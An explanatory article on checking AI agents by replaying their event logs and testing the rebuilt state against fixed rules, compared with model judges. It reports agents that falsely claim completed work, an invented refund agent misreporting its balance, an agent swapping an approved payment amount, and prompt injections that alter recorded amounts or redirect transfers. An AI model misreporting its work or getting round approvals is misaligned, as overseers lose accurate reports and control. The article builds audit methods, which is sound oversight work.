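# Auditing AI agents by recomputing their state from logs instead of asking a second model

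## What does it mean to check an agent by recomputing its state?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it can also look up an order in a database, pay a refund, edit a file or send an email. To make a tool call, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. A long job can take hundreds of these calls. At the end, the agent usually writes a short summary of its work for the person who requested the job.

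Someone checking an AI agent's work may want to know whether the agent's account of it is true and whether the agent kept to the rules. Many developers ask a second language model, called a model judge, for a verdict based on the record of the run. In a recomputed check, an ordinary program reaches the verdict without a language model. It works out from the record what state the agent's actions produced, then tests that state against rules set before the run began.

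### State, events and replay

State is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as an account's balance, an order's status, a folder's contents or the list of people allowed to open it. An event is one thing that happened, such as a payment or a change to a file. An event log records events in order, and software may add entries to the end but never alter earlier ones. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent runtime called ActiveGraph, in which each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, the name of whatever produced it, a timestamp and, if there is one, a pointer to the event that triggered it. No single entry of this kind contains the whole current state, so a program has to derive it from the log.

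The derivation is short. Let s₀ be the state before the agent starts, and let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the events in the log. A fixed function f takes a state and one event and returns the state that follows:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, eₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, n

The program applies f to s₀ and e₁ and gets s₁, applies f to s₁ and e₂ and gets s₂, and carries on until it reaches sₙ, the final state. This procedure is replay. It makes no new call to the model, which might answer differently a second time. A fixed test T then takes the final state together with the whole history and returns a verdict:

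verdict = T(sₙ; e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

T needs the history as well as the final state. A closing balance cannot show whether a manager approved a payment before or an hour after it went out, because the balance is the same either way.

Programmers call it a fold when they apply one function step by step along a list. A fold is useful to an auditor because f has no inputs besides the previous state and the next event. Two people who start from the same s₀ and the same events therefore get the same sₙ, even on different machines and in different years. They can also stop early to inspect any intermediate state. *L3M* (2026) describes another agent system with an append-only log. The system replays, rewinds or branches a session by running the same fold over a longer or shorter opening stretch of the log.

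The test T consists of frozen rules, which are conditions written as code or formal logic. Each rule and its version are fixed before the run they apply to, so nobody can change the rule after seeing the result. Because T is separate from f, an auditor can still apply a different set of rules to an old history. *Faramesh* (2026), for example, describes a system that authorizes agents' actions and re-evaluates past requests under a new policy without repeating any of the actions. T can also have more than two outcomes. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow three for a machine-checkable rule: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the record lacks a field needed to decide.

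In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026), a program rebuilds the state of a simulated environment from a journal, without calling a model, and compares the result with checkpoints saved during the run. A match shows that the record is consistent with itself, but not that the recorded events were the right ones.

### Where the idea comes from

Recomputing state from a log predates AI. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a database transaction as a transformation of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures and is correct, which makes each transaction one application of something like f. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a way of designing software in which every change to an application is logged as an event, so a program can discard the current state and rebuild it by running the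 events again on an empty application. The essay treats an ordinary account as an example of this design, since its entries record everything that changed its value. Financial auditors check such entries by what the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence from the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, calls recalculation and reperformance. It defines recalculation as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information" and reperformance as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company staff originally carried out. Replay is close to recalculation, while running a rule about approvals over the log again is close to reperformance. The standard also covers inquiry, which means questioning the company's own people, and an agent's closing message is roughly equivalent to an answer to an inquiry. Under the standard, inquiry alone does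 not give an auditor enough evidence to support a conclusion about a control.

### What the agent reports, what the log records, and what the events add up to

A recomputed check distinguishes the agent's report, the log and the actual outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behavior, has an example in which an agent tells the user that all five files were uploaded, although the log correctly shows that the tool returned three successes and two failures.

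Such gaps are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files and computed from the tool records which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the reader, either by claiming a full review or by not disclosing that the review was incomplete. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents on a benchmark that compares the final database state with the required one. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent announced success at the end.

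A less obvious problem is that every entry in a log can also be accurate while the resulting state is not what the user requested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". All of these steps took place, but the agent had created the branch in the main repository, while the pull request that the user wanted updated followed a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the project. A reader who checked each entry separately would have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, the reader would have to work out what state the steps produced and compare it with the state the user had requested.

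A recomputed state consists of numbers and fields, but an agent's report is usually prose, so something has to interpret the report before the two can be compared. Smyth and colleagues used a model judge, which saw the report and the computed list of opened files but not the transcript. Advani used text patterns that find phrases indicating completion or refusal. On a sample of 200 failed runs, the patterns agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time, and GPT-5, using the same definitions, agreed with them 83.5% of the time. Another benchmark, AppWorld, didn't need this step because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish. Developers who want a report that a program can check would do well to have their agents fill in fields too.

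### A refund pool, recomputed

Take an invented shop whose agent pays refunds out of a pool of $500. The shop has three rules:

1. Any refund above $100 needs an earlier approval, for the same order and within the previous 24 hours.
2. No customer may receive more than $150 in refunds in one day.
3. The agent may grant refunds only for reasonable complaints.

One morning the log shows three events, all for the same customer. The agent then reports that it paid one refund of $120 and that $380 remains in the pool.

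To recompute the state, the shop needs an f for two types of event. When the event is an approval, f adds it to the list of approvals and leaves the money alone. When the event is a refund, f subtracts the amount from the pool and adds it to the customer's total for the day. Replay gives the following:

| Time | Event | Pool afterwards | Customer's refunds that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $500 | $0 |
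| 09:10 | Approval for order A | $500 | $0 |
| 09:12 | Refund of $120 on order A | $380 | $120 |
| 09:40 | Refund of $80 on order B | $300 | $200 |

The pool holds $300 and the agent paid two refunds, so the report is wrong about both the balance and the number of refunds. Someone who checked only whether the report was consistent with itself would have missed this, because a pool of $500 less one refund of $120 does leave $380. The report exactly matches the table's state at 09:12, so its error is that it omits the second refund. Replay doesn't show whether the agent lost track of that refund or concealed it, but the report is false in either case.

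For rule 1, the program looks at every refund r above $100 and searches for an approval a such that

order(a) = order(r) and 0 < time(r) − time(a) ≤ 24 hours

The $120 refund has an approval for order A from two minutes earlier. The $80 refund is under the threshold and doesn't need one, so the agent followed rule 1. If the approval had arrived at 09:15 instead, the agent would have broken the rule but the final pool would still be $300, which is why T takes the history as an input.

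Rule 2 limits each customer's refunds to $150 per day, and here they total $200. The agent broke the rule at 09:40, by $50. Neither refund exceeds the limit alone, so no single log entry shows the breach. The two refunds also have different order numbers, but the program can add them together because the log names the customer. Without that field, rule 2 would be undecidable from the record, which is the third outcome that Nian and colleagues allow. Whoever writes the rule must also decide beforehand whether "one day" means a calendar day or any 24-hour period. The agent broke the rule under both readings here, but the same refunds at 23:50 and 00:10 would break it only under the second.

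The check cannot answer rule 3. The shop could add a missing customer field to its log, but deciding what is "reasonable" requires interpretation, which f does not do. The check should report rule 3 as "unanswered", and its designer has to make sure that this result is not counted as a pass.

The check finds that the pool is $300, the agent's report is false, rule 1 is met, rule 2 is broken and rule 3 is open. The false report and the broken cap are separate faults that occurred at different times. *HINTBench* also has its annotators treat an action and the later report of it separately, because an agent can overspend and admit it, or stay within every limit and misdescribe what it did. All of the check's results depend on the log. If someone had deleted the 09:40 entry, the same program would have computed $380 and confirmed the agent's report.

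### The same case before a model judge

A model judge receives the case as text. Its prompt would typically contain the transcript (the customer's messages, the tool calls, their results and the agent's closing report), the shop's three rules in plain English, and an instruction to return a verdict. Advani, for instance, asked judges for a yes or no on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a level of confidence.

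With only three events, a current model would very probably get the sums right, connect orders A and B to one customer and reject the report, but using a model as judge does not guarantee this. No table of balances exists unless the judge writes one out, and even then each figure is text that the model generated. The judge also reads the closing report, which is not an input to f, and the report can sway its verdict. Advani found that judges scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher as "completed" when the agent used the vocabulary of completion, regardless of what had happened, and that a checklist in the prompt did not fix this. A closing line such as "one refund of $120, pool at $380" is the kind of language that would produce this effect. The five judge models in that experiment all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones.

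The judge is more useful than the recomputed check on rule 3. Suppose the transcript shows that the customer's kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that the second order came a day late. The judge can call the first complaint reasonable and the second doubtful, and give reasons for both. Another judge, or the same judge on another run, might decide differently about the late parcel. But the shop still gets an answer, which the recomputed check did not provide, and a manager can read the reasons and overrule it.

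Anthropic's guide splits the grading of a refund task between code and a model. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund has been processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A model with a written rubric decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

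### The case for each method

Someone who prefers model judges can point out that the shop offers refunds to treat customers fairly, and that the program can't check rule 3, the rule closest to that aim. Fixed rules also give wrong results in cases that nobody foresaw when writing them. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. The model failed the test as written. A judge that can read both the policy and the customer's request might recognize such a case, but a program that compares fields can't unless somebody wrote the exception into it. Judges are also quick to set up, since a developer can run one on a transcript on the first day, with no function f, no agreed log format and no rules in code. Anthropic notes that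 model graders give varying answers, cost more than code and need calibration against human graders. A developer may well accept these drawbacks to get an opinion on questions that code cannot answer.

One argument for recomputation is that other people can check a disputed verdict. If the shop tells its payment provider that the agent broke the daily cap, it can hand over the log, the function and rule 2. The provider, a regulator or the agent's developer can then run the function and get the same result, $200 against a limit of $150. Anyone who still rejects the finding has to argue either that the log is wrong or that $150 was the wrong limit. If a second model had judged the agent instead, they would have only a paragraph of explanation and the option of asking again, which might produce a different verdict. The agent's closing message, however confident, cannot change the recomputed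 total. The program also takes so little compute that the shop can run it over every refund it pays. The PCAOB standard includes this kind of complete examination as an option when an auditor can automate a procedure and apply it to every item in an account.

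## How is an agent's state rebuilt from its log?

Applying recorded events in order is easy if the log is complete, so most of the engineering goes into making it complete. A run depends on values that the agent's software cannot recompute later, such as the model's replies or the time. If the replay program has to fetch any of these again, it may get a different value and arrive at a different state, so the recorder has to save each one when it first appears.

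### What the recorder has to save

| Value | Why a second attempt may differ | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | The model may answer the same prompt differently | The whole response and the request that led to it |
| Tool result | The database or website may have changed | The result, the tool's name and the arguments |
| Clock reading | Time has moved on | The time the program used |
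| Random value | A new draw gives a new number | The number drawn |
| Identifier | Many programs create identifiers at random | The identifier, or the counter that produced it |

The record also has to identify the setup. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a test method for tool-using agents, lists the case, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the output parser, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. It also recommends saving the sampling settings the developer requested alongside those the software actually sent to the provider.

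In *L3M*, the first record in an agent's log is its full system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any task), so a replay starts from the instructions the agent had. But the software also adds a few model-specific notes to each request and doesn't log them. To rebuild exactly what the model received, an auditor needs those notes and the version of the code that formatted them, but neither is needed to add up what the agent paid. *Faramesh* sets a stricter standard for the authorization decisions it covers. It counts a record as complete only if a program can evaluate the decision again from that record alone, without the agent's reasoning or any live system.

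Actions in the outside world need two log entries, one for the request and one for the result. L3M writes the request to the log before the action starts. If the process crashes before the result of a payment comes back, the log contains only the request. Replaying the log can't show whether the money was sent, so someone has to ask the payment provider.

Developers can put the recorder in different places. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records every exchange with a model or an outside service, then supplies the recorded answers during replay while blocking all outgoing traffic. Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score, across 250 replays of five workloads. Developers don't have to rewrite the agent to use a proxy. But a clock reading or a random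 number inside the agent's own process never crosses the network, so the proxy can't capture it without help from the agent's software.

### Replaying a model call without calling the model

ActiveGraph, the runtime that Nakajima describes, handles these values inside the agent's software. Its state is a graph of objects, such as companies, documents and claims, with typed links between them. Small pieces of code called behaviors react to changes in the graph, sometimes call a model or a tool, and write the outcome to the log as new events. The runtime then applies those events to the graph, which no code edits directly.

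An auditor can replay such a log in two ways. The simpler way is to apply the recorded events in order, which rebuilds the final graph but doesn't test whether the agent's software would have produced those events. To test that, the auditor has to run the behaviors again on the recorded inputs and compare the events they write with the ones in the log.

The second kind of replay works only if a behavior always does the same thing given the same inputs. Nakajima calls the conditions for this a determinism contract. A behavior must not read the clock, draw a random number or create a new identifier directly. It takes the time from the event that triggered it, and identifiers from a generator that repeats the same sequence on each replay. It may access files and the network only through the runtime's tool and model functions. It also must not depend on shared variables that change between firings.

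A behavior that calls a language model breaks this contract the first time it runs, since the same prompt can yield different answers. ActiveGraph permits the call and records the response. Let x be the full request, M the model, and h a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. On the first run, the response y is a draw from M, and the log stores it under the fingerprint of the request:

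y ~ M(x), and the log stores the pair (h(x), y)

On replay, the runtime looks the response up in C, the table of stored pairs, and never contacts the model:

y = C(h(x))

C returns the same y every time, so the behavior now has fixed inputs and must write the same events as before. The log now supplies the response, which the behavior previously had to obtain itself. Nakajima claims determinism only for replaying an existing log, since a fresh run of the agent remains unpredictable.

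The fingerprint covers the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. Changing one character of the prompt changes the fingerprint, so the lookup fails. When this happens, ActiveGraph's default "permissive" mode calls the live model and adds the new answer to the new run. That suits a developer who has edited a prompt and wants to see the effect, but it would be a mistake in an audit because the result would mix recorded answers with new ones. An auditor should treat a request with no recorded answer as a replay failure. Cutting off the network, as agrepl does, is a simple way to enforce this.

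### Matching each request to its recorded answer

A replay program that returns the recorded answers in their original order, without checking the requests, can fail a test over a harmless change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, gives an example. A developer changes a prompt, and the agent now looks up the policy before the submission instead of after it. The order makes no difference to the job, but the test fails because the replay returns the submission when the agent asks for the policy.

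Matching on the content of the request fixes that problem but can't distinguish identical requests that should get different answers. Suppose an agent checks an account balance, makes a payment and checks the balance again. Both checks have the same fingerprint because they use the same tool with the same arguments, but the right answers differ, so the program has to distinguish the first check from the second. The replay in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which covers debugging for systems of several agents, releases a recorded result only after checking both the position of the call in the run and the content of the request in a standard form.

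For an audit of one finished run, it makes sense to require both, because a change in the order of events would be a finding. A developer testing a modified agent needs more tolerance, at least until the agent does something the original run never did. After that, the recorded answers no longer apply, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also notes.

### Finding the first event that differs

ActiveGraph's strict mode runs the behaviors again and compares the new events with the recorded ones, one at a time. If eₖ is the k-th event in the log and e′ₖ is the k-th event of the replay, the runtime stops at the smallest k for which

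e′ₖ ≠ eₖ

and reports an error that points to that event.

The first difference matters most because later ones may be consequences of it. Suppose a behavior breaks the contract by reading the computer's clock to decide whether a deadline has passed. The original run took place before the deadline, but the replay takes place a week later, after the deadline, so it marks the task as late. That event triggers a reminder, which triggers a model call that the log doesn't contain, and the replay soon stops matching the log altogether. A full list of differences would consist mostly of these consequences, so an auditor can find the behavior that read the clock more easily from the first difference.

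ActiveGraph has no check that catches such code before it runs. A behavior that violates the contract works normally the first time, and the violation shows up only in a strict replay or when a developer branches the run. The comparison catches only violations that change an event. The same faulty behavior would have passed if the replay had also taken place before the deadline.

Nakajima tests the design with a demonstration that comes with the software. An agent researches three sample companies for an investor and produces 671 events, which fold into 93 objects and 76 links. Its 103 model calls and 48 tool calls were all answered from recorded responses, and two runs produced logs that matched byte for byte. This is good evidence that the surrounding code is deterministic for this workload, but the test doesn't include a live model. Nakajima also reports no trial in which someone planted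 a fault to see whether strict mode found the right event. The runtime has no checkpoints yet, so it replays even a million-event log from the beginning, and Nakajima does not resolve how to order events when several machines write to the same graph.

### Putting events and states in a standard form

Replay requires a definite order of events. Timestamps don't always provide one, because two events can have the same timestamp and two machines' clocks can differ, so most designs number the entries. L3M lets only one process append to an agent's log, so events are ordered by when they were written to it.

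Once the program has rebuilt the state, it has to compare the result with the state that the system stored during the run. Comparing the two files directly may fail for trivial reasons. These two lines contain the same facts but different bytes:

- {"order": "A", "status": "paid"}
- {"status":"paid","order":"A"}

The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way to write any given set of facts. The program converts the state to that form and hashes the result. Identical states then produce the same hash, and in practice even a small difference produces a different one.

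ESAA, a system for software projects in which agents propose changes and ordinary code applies them, makes this comparison in a step called verify. The pseudocode that dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, gives for it has five stages:

1. Rebuild the project's task list from the event log.
2. Leave out the information about the run itself, including the stored hash. A hash can't be part of the data that it summarizes.
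3. Write what remains as text with the field names in alphabetical order, no extra spaces and a fixed character encoding.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of that text, a fingerprint of 64 characters.
5. Compare it with the hash in the stored state file, and return "ok" if they are equal or "mismatch" if they are not.

The last stage can miss changes to the stored task list because the function reads only the stored hash, not the list itself. If someone changed a task in the state file from "todo" to "done" and left the old hash in place, the rebuilt hash would still equal the stored one, and verify would return "ok". A developer who builds on this design should also hash the contents of the stored file, so that the comparison covers the tasks people read. The hash also doesn't cover the run's own status, which is one of the fields left out in stage 2.

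Sorting field names doesn't remove every trivial difference. In dos Santos Filho's Python code, the whole number 300 and the decimal 300.0 produce different text and therefore different hashes. Lists also keep their order, so two programs that collect the same tasks in a different sequence will produce different hashes. Anyone who wants an independent party to reproduce a hash has to settle these details in advance. Storing money as a whole number of cents avoids one of the more common mismatches.

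The evidence for ESAA comes from two projects, and verify returned "ok" in both. One was a landing page with 9 tasks and 49 events, for which dos Santos Filho simulated the controlling software by combining existing coding tools. The other was a clinic dashboard, where four agents worked in parallel and generated 86 events. Only 31 of the dashboard's 50 tasks were done, so "ok" means that the log and the stored state agree, not that the work is complete. The dashboard's log contains only 30 completion events, so either one finished task came from the starting state or one of the counts is wrong. This project also used a shorter list of event types that left out file changes, so replaying its log rebuilds the task board but not the code. Dos Santos Filho reports no trial with an altered log or state file, and lists an official command-line tool for verify as future work.

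### Checking each record against the one before

A hash comparison reveals that two states differ but not where they parted. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe a log whose records make it possible to look for the break. Each record holds the status of one item before the change and its status afterwards. For consecutive records k − 1 and k about the same item, replay requires that

beforeₖ = afterₖ₋₁

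and treats any mismatch as a sign that the log is corrupt.

Suppose an order moves from "requested" to "approved" and then to "paid". If the approval record is missing, the next record starts from "approved" although the previous one ended at "requested", and the replay stops there. The program can detect this gap without a stored copy of the final state, so the test is useful when only the log has survived.

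The before-and-after test misses some changes to the log. It can't detect that the last record was deleted, because there is no later record to compare. Some actions leave an item's status unchanged, so removing one of those records creates no mismatch either. The test also doesn't cover amounts and deadlines, which are in separate fields, so somebody could change a payment from $80 to $800 without affecting either status. Each record also has a version number for its item, and if those numbers run without gaps, a missing one would reveal a deletion from the middle of the log. Neither check would catch a person who can rewrite all the records consistently. Preventing that requires protecting the log against tampering.

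Mnemosyne also keeps records of actions that are later reversed. For example, a cancelled hotel booking stays in the log, and a later record cancels it. When the program rebuilds the current state, it skips records that later ones have cancelled or replaced, but an auditor can still read the full history. In seven test scenarios with cancellations and replacements, simpler methods of rebuilding the state made seven errors, while Mnemosyne made none. Chang and Geng also rebuilt states from logs of up to 10,000 operations and found no mismatches in the samples they checked. They didn't report testing the program on a corrupted log, so the before-and-after test has no measured detection rate.

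### Keeping the version of the rules that applied

Developers change the function that turns events into state. If the shop in the refund example began to deduct a fee from its pool for each refund, replaying last year's log with the new function would produce a balance that the shop never had, even though the log was correct and the function was correct for new refunds.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026), a system that records an agent's decisions before they take effect, solves this by tying each history to a version of the rules. It groups an agent's steps into a unit of work called a saga, such as handling one loan application. The first record of every saga holds the version number of the rules that govern which steps may follow which. The system writes this number itself, so the agent can't choose it. On replay, the program uses that version of the rules and stops if it doesn't have it. The saga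 also records the policy that applied when it began, such as which payments need a person's approval. An auditor needs this original policy to establish whether the agent complied at the time. *Faramesh* instead re-evaluates old requests under a new policy, which lets an auditor estimate what a policy change would have done.

To check that new versions still rebuild the same states from old histories, Arslan keeps a collection of recorded histories with the state each one produced. An automated test replays them all whenever the code changes. The rules have changed three times so far, and each time every older history gave exactly the same result as before. Arslan points out that the test covers only the histories in the collection. A developer could change how the system treats a rarer case that isn't in the collection, forget to raise the version number and get no warning.

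The first of those rule changes followed from a flaw that replay had not revealed. While preparing an experiment, Arslan found that the system tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, not to the amount approved. In a trial, an agent asked for approval to pay 100, and the approver answered "ok for 100". The agent had meanwhile changed the amount to 1,000,000, and the system applied the approval to the larger payment. The audit program derived each decision again from the facts recorded beside it and reported no errors, because each record was valid on its own. To detect the change, it would have had to compare the amount in the question with the amount in the final decision.

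Version 2 of the rules forbids the swap, but a history from before the change still replays as valid under version 1, which allowed it. Arslan therefore added a separate audit finding that flags a changed proposal in old logs. Replaying each history under its original rules keeps later rule changes from altering the result, even when the result was wrong. An auditor who learns of a flaw in an old version therefore has to search the old histories for cases it let through.

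Janus has more test results for its replay than the other systems here. Arslan's program re-derived the state of all 287 finished sagas from tests that repeatedly killed the software while it was working. It did the same for all 100 sagas in each of three experiments with a real model. All of these ran on one laptop, and nobody except Arslan has deployed the system.

### Why running the agent again is weaker evidence

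Some developers use the word "replay" to mean giving the recorded inputs to a live model and letting it act again, which is usually called re-execution. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, separates re-execution from rebuilding a run using stored responses. It claims determinism only for the mode that uses stored responses.

In Arslan's loan experiment, a model extracted details from 50 loan applications. When Arslan repeated this step with the same prompt, random seed and sampling settings, one of the 50 outputs changed. In another repetition, a different one changed. In one of the three experiments, Arslan also ran ten applications through the model under five seeds each, and the model approved one of them under some seeds and declined it under others.

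Even a rate of one in 50 adds up over a long run. If each call independently had a 2% chance of differing, a run of 103 model calls like ActiveGraph's demonstration would repeat exactly only about one time in eight. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from one model and one short task. The experiment behind that rate used a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word, and Arslan did not confirm that the provider honored the seed. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a seed doesn't guarantee exact repetition, either from a remote service or on a local machine.

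Developers often try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the word with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. Computers round their results when they add decimal numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change a score. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny change can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. The model request that Nakajima prints from ActiveGraph's log sets the temperature to zero, but the runtime still stores the response.

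An auditor's main problem with re-execution is that its results are hard to interpret. Suppose the log shows that an agent approved a loan, and a second run declines it. The log may be false, or the model may have answered differently this time. A matching result is also weak evidence that the log is accurate, since a forged entry could record what the model would usually do. The provider may also have replaced the model since the first run. Arslan used a model under a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version, and kept no fingerprint of the version that ran. Unless the auditor builds a simulated environment, the second run may also send real payments.

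Re-execution can show how consistently an agent behaves. A bank deciding whether to let a model recommend loans would want to know if one application in ten got a different outcome when the random seed changed. Replay can't show this because it reproduces a single run, however unusual that run was.

Auditing a machine that contains a language model differs from auditing the computers that PeerReview was designed for. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published PeerReview in 2007 as a system for holding the computers in a network accountable. As Arslan summarizes it, the auditor replays a computer's log against a deterministic reference implementation, a trusted copy of the software that the computer is supposed to run. The copy receives the recorded inputs, and its outputs should match the recorded outputs. A difference is evidence of a fault only because a correct machine would always produce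 the same outputs from the same inputs.

If an auditor applied PeerReview's method directly to an agent, with a second copy of the model as the reference, the audit would wrongly flag the agent whenever the copy phrased something differently. Systems such as Janus and ActiveGraph keep the method but treat the model as part of the outside world, like a customer or a website, and its responses as inputs. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that applies the responses, checks permissions and writes records, and a reference copy can reproduce all of that exactly. The auditor cannot recompute the model's choices.

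### A consistent record of a poor decision

A successful replay shows that applying the recorded rules to the recorded events produces the stored state. If the auditor also reruns the surrounding code, a successful replay shows that the code produces the same events when given the same model responses. Neither result shows whether those responses were good.

In one of Arslan's experiments, the bank's limit of €5,000 per loan was in the system's rules but not in the model's instructions. The model recommended six loans above the limit, including one of €15,000 for solar panels, which its output described as reasonable. A separate program refused all six payments. Replay reproduced every saga in that experiment, including the recommendations above the limit and the refusals.

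Errors in reading are harder to catch because they corrupt the facts that the rules depend on. One application for €40,000 contained an instruction telling the model to output a smaller amount, and the model recorded €4,000. Each rule then tested €4,000 against the limit of €5,000. A second agent running on the same model happened to decline the application because it stated no purpose, but did not flag the wrong amount. When Arslan replaced the second agent with a program that approved everything, Janus paid out the €4,000. The log passed verification and each decision followed correctly from the recorded amount, so the error could be found only by checking the text of the application.

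## How are fixed rules applied to a recorded history?

Replay gives an auditor an ordered history of events and the state they produced. The test T then applies fixed rules to both. The difficulty of checking a rule depends mostly on how much of the history it refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) divides rules for agents into four classes, listed here from easiest to hardest to check.

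| What the rule is about | Example | What a program needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No transfer above $1,000 | The current tool call |
| An action and earlier data | No transfer to a payee who is new to the account | The current call and earlier entries |
| An action and a time limit | No data export without consent in the past 24 hours | The same, plus reliable clock times |
| The meaning of free text | No message that gives harmful advice | An interpretation of the text |

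Many agent guardrails test one call at a time, so they can miss violations that depend on earlier events. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run the money goes to a supplier from the transaction history, while in the attacked run it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The transfer looks equally ordinary in both, so a checker has to compare the payee with the earlier entries.

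### Writing the approval rule as a formula

Rules of this kind can be written in temporal logic, a compact notation for statements about sequences of events. Each symbol has an exact meaning, so one general program can check any rule written in the notation, within some technical limits. A programmer could instead write separate code for each rule, but other people would then have to read all of that code to find out what it enforces.

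In ordinary logic a statement is simply true or false. In temporal logic it is true or false at a particular position in the log, and special symbols refer to other positions. The version used here is metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that formulas can refer to things such as orders and amounts and make claims about all of them, and "metric" means that they can measure time. Rule 1 of the refund example, which requires a recent approval for any refund above $100, looks like this:

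□ ∀o ∀m ( (refund(o, m) ∧ m > 100) → ◆(0, 24h] approval(o) )

| Symbols | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| □ | At every position in the log, |
| ∀o ∀m | for every order o and every amount m, |
| refund(o, m) | if the event here is a refund of m dollars on order o |
| ∧ m > 100 | and m is more than 100, |
| → | then |
| ◆(0, 24h] | at some earlier time, no more than 24 hours ago, |
| approval(o) | there was an approval for order o. |

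The letter o appears on both sides of the arrow, so an approval for a different order doesn't count. The square bracket after 24h includes a gap of exactly 24 hours, and the round bracket before the 0 excludes a gap of zero. If the shop records times only to the minute, a refund made 30 seconds after its approval may have the same timestamp, and the formula would then treat the refund as a breach.

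### Deciding the rule one event at a time

A monitor is a program that reads a log and a formula and reports every position where the formula fails. MonPoly is a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, it takes three files: a list of event types and their fields, the formula, and the log. It looks for violations directly by evaluating the opposite of the rule, where ¬ means "not":

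refund(o, m) ∧ m > 100 ∧ ¬ ◆(0, 24h] approval(o)

Any order and amount that make this true are a violation, and MonPoly prints them with the time and position.

MonPoly doesn't reread the whole log at each event. It keeps a small table of the earlier facts that could still matter, a method that Basin, Krstić and colleagues set out in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*. For rule 1, the table contains recent approvals, and a monitor could handle each event in four steps:

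1. Delete approvals more than 24 hours old from the table.
2. If the current event is a refund above $100, look for an approval of the same order with an earlier time.
3. If there isn't one, report a violation.
4. If the current event is an approval, add it to the table.

Suppose the agent in the refund example also pays $130 on order A the next morning. The monitor then proceeds as follows:

| Event | Approvals in the table afterwards | Result |
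|---|---|---|
| 09:10, approval for order A | A, 09:10 | No refund to check |
| 09:12, refund of $120 on order A | A, 09:10 | Approval found |
| 09:40, refund of $80 on order B | A, 09:10 | Below the threshold |
| 09:11 next day, refund of $130 on order A | None | Violation: order A, $130 |

The last refund fails because the approval expired a minute earlier. Without the 24-hour limit, the monitor would need to store only a yes or no for each order. Demir and Ulus (2026) explain in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* that an untimed condition needs only its result from the previous step, whereas a timed one needs a stored set of time points.

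Rule 1 refers only to the past, so the monitor can check it as soon as the agent requests the refund. The shop could use the same formula to block the payment. Rules about the future take longer to check. One example in the MonPoly paper requires a manager to approve every published report within six days, so the monitor can't report a missing approval until the six days have passed. If the log ends before then without an approval, the monitor can't determine whether the rule was broken.

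The method can handle very large logs. In a project with Google, researchers used MonPoly to check more than 26 billion events from two years of logs. They split the logs into slices and monitored each slice separately.

### Adding up amounts

Rule 2, the daily cap of $150 per customer, requires a sum. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that the basic logic of past events has no numerical totals, so it can't naturally express a limit on a rate over a moving period. MonPoly adds counts, sums and averages to its logic.

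Basin and his co-authors illustrate this with a limit of $10,000 in withdrawals per user over 30 days. In their sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of $12,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but the withdrawals are 40 days apart, so he stays within the limit.

This rule is easy to write incorrectly because MonPoly treats the matching facts as a set, in which identical items appear only once. Alice's two withdrawals are for the same amount, so a formula that recorded only the user and amount would count $6,000 once and miss the breach. The paper's formula prevents this by including each withdrawal's position in the log. The faulty version would run without an error message, so anyone who writes such a rule should test it on a log with two equal payments.

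### Recorded attacks replayed through MonPoly

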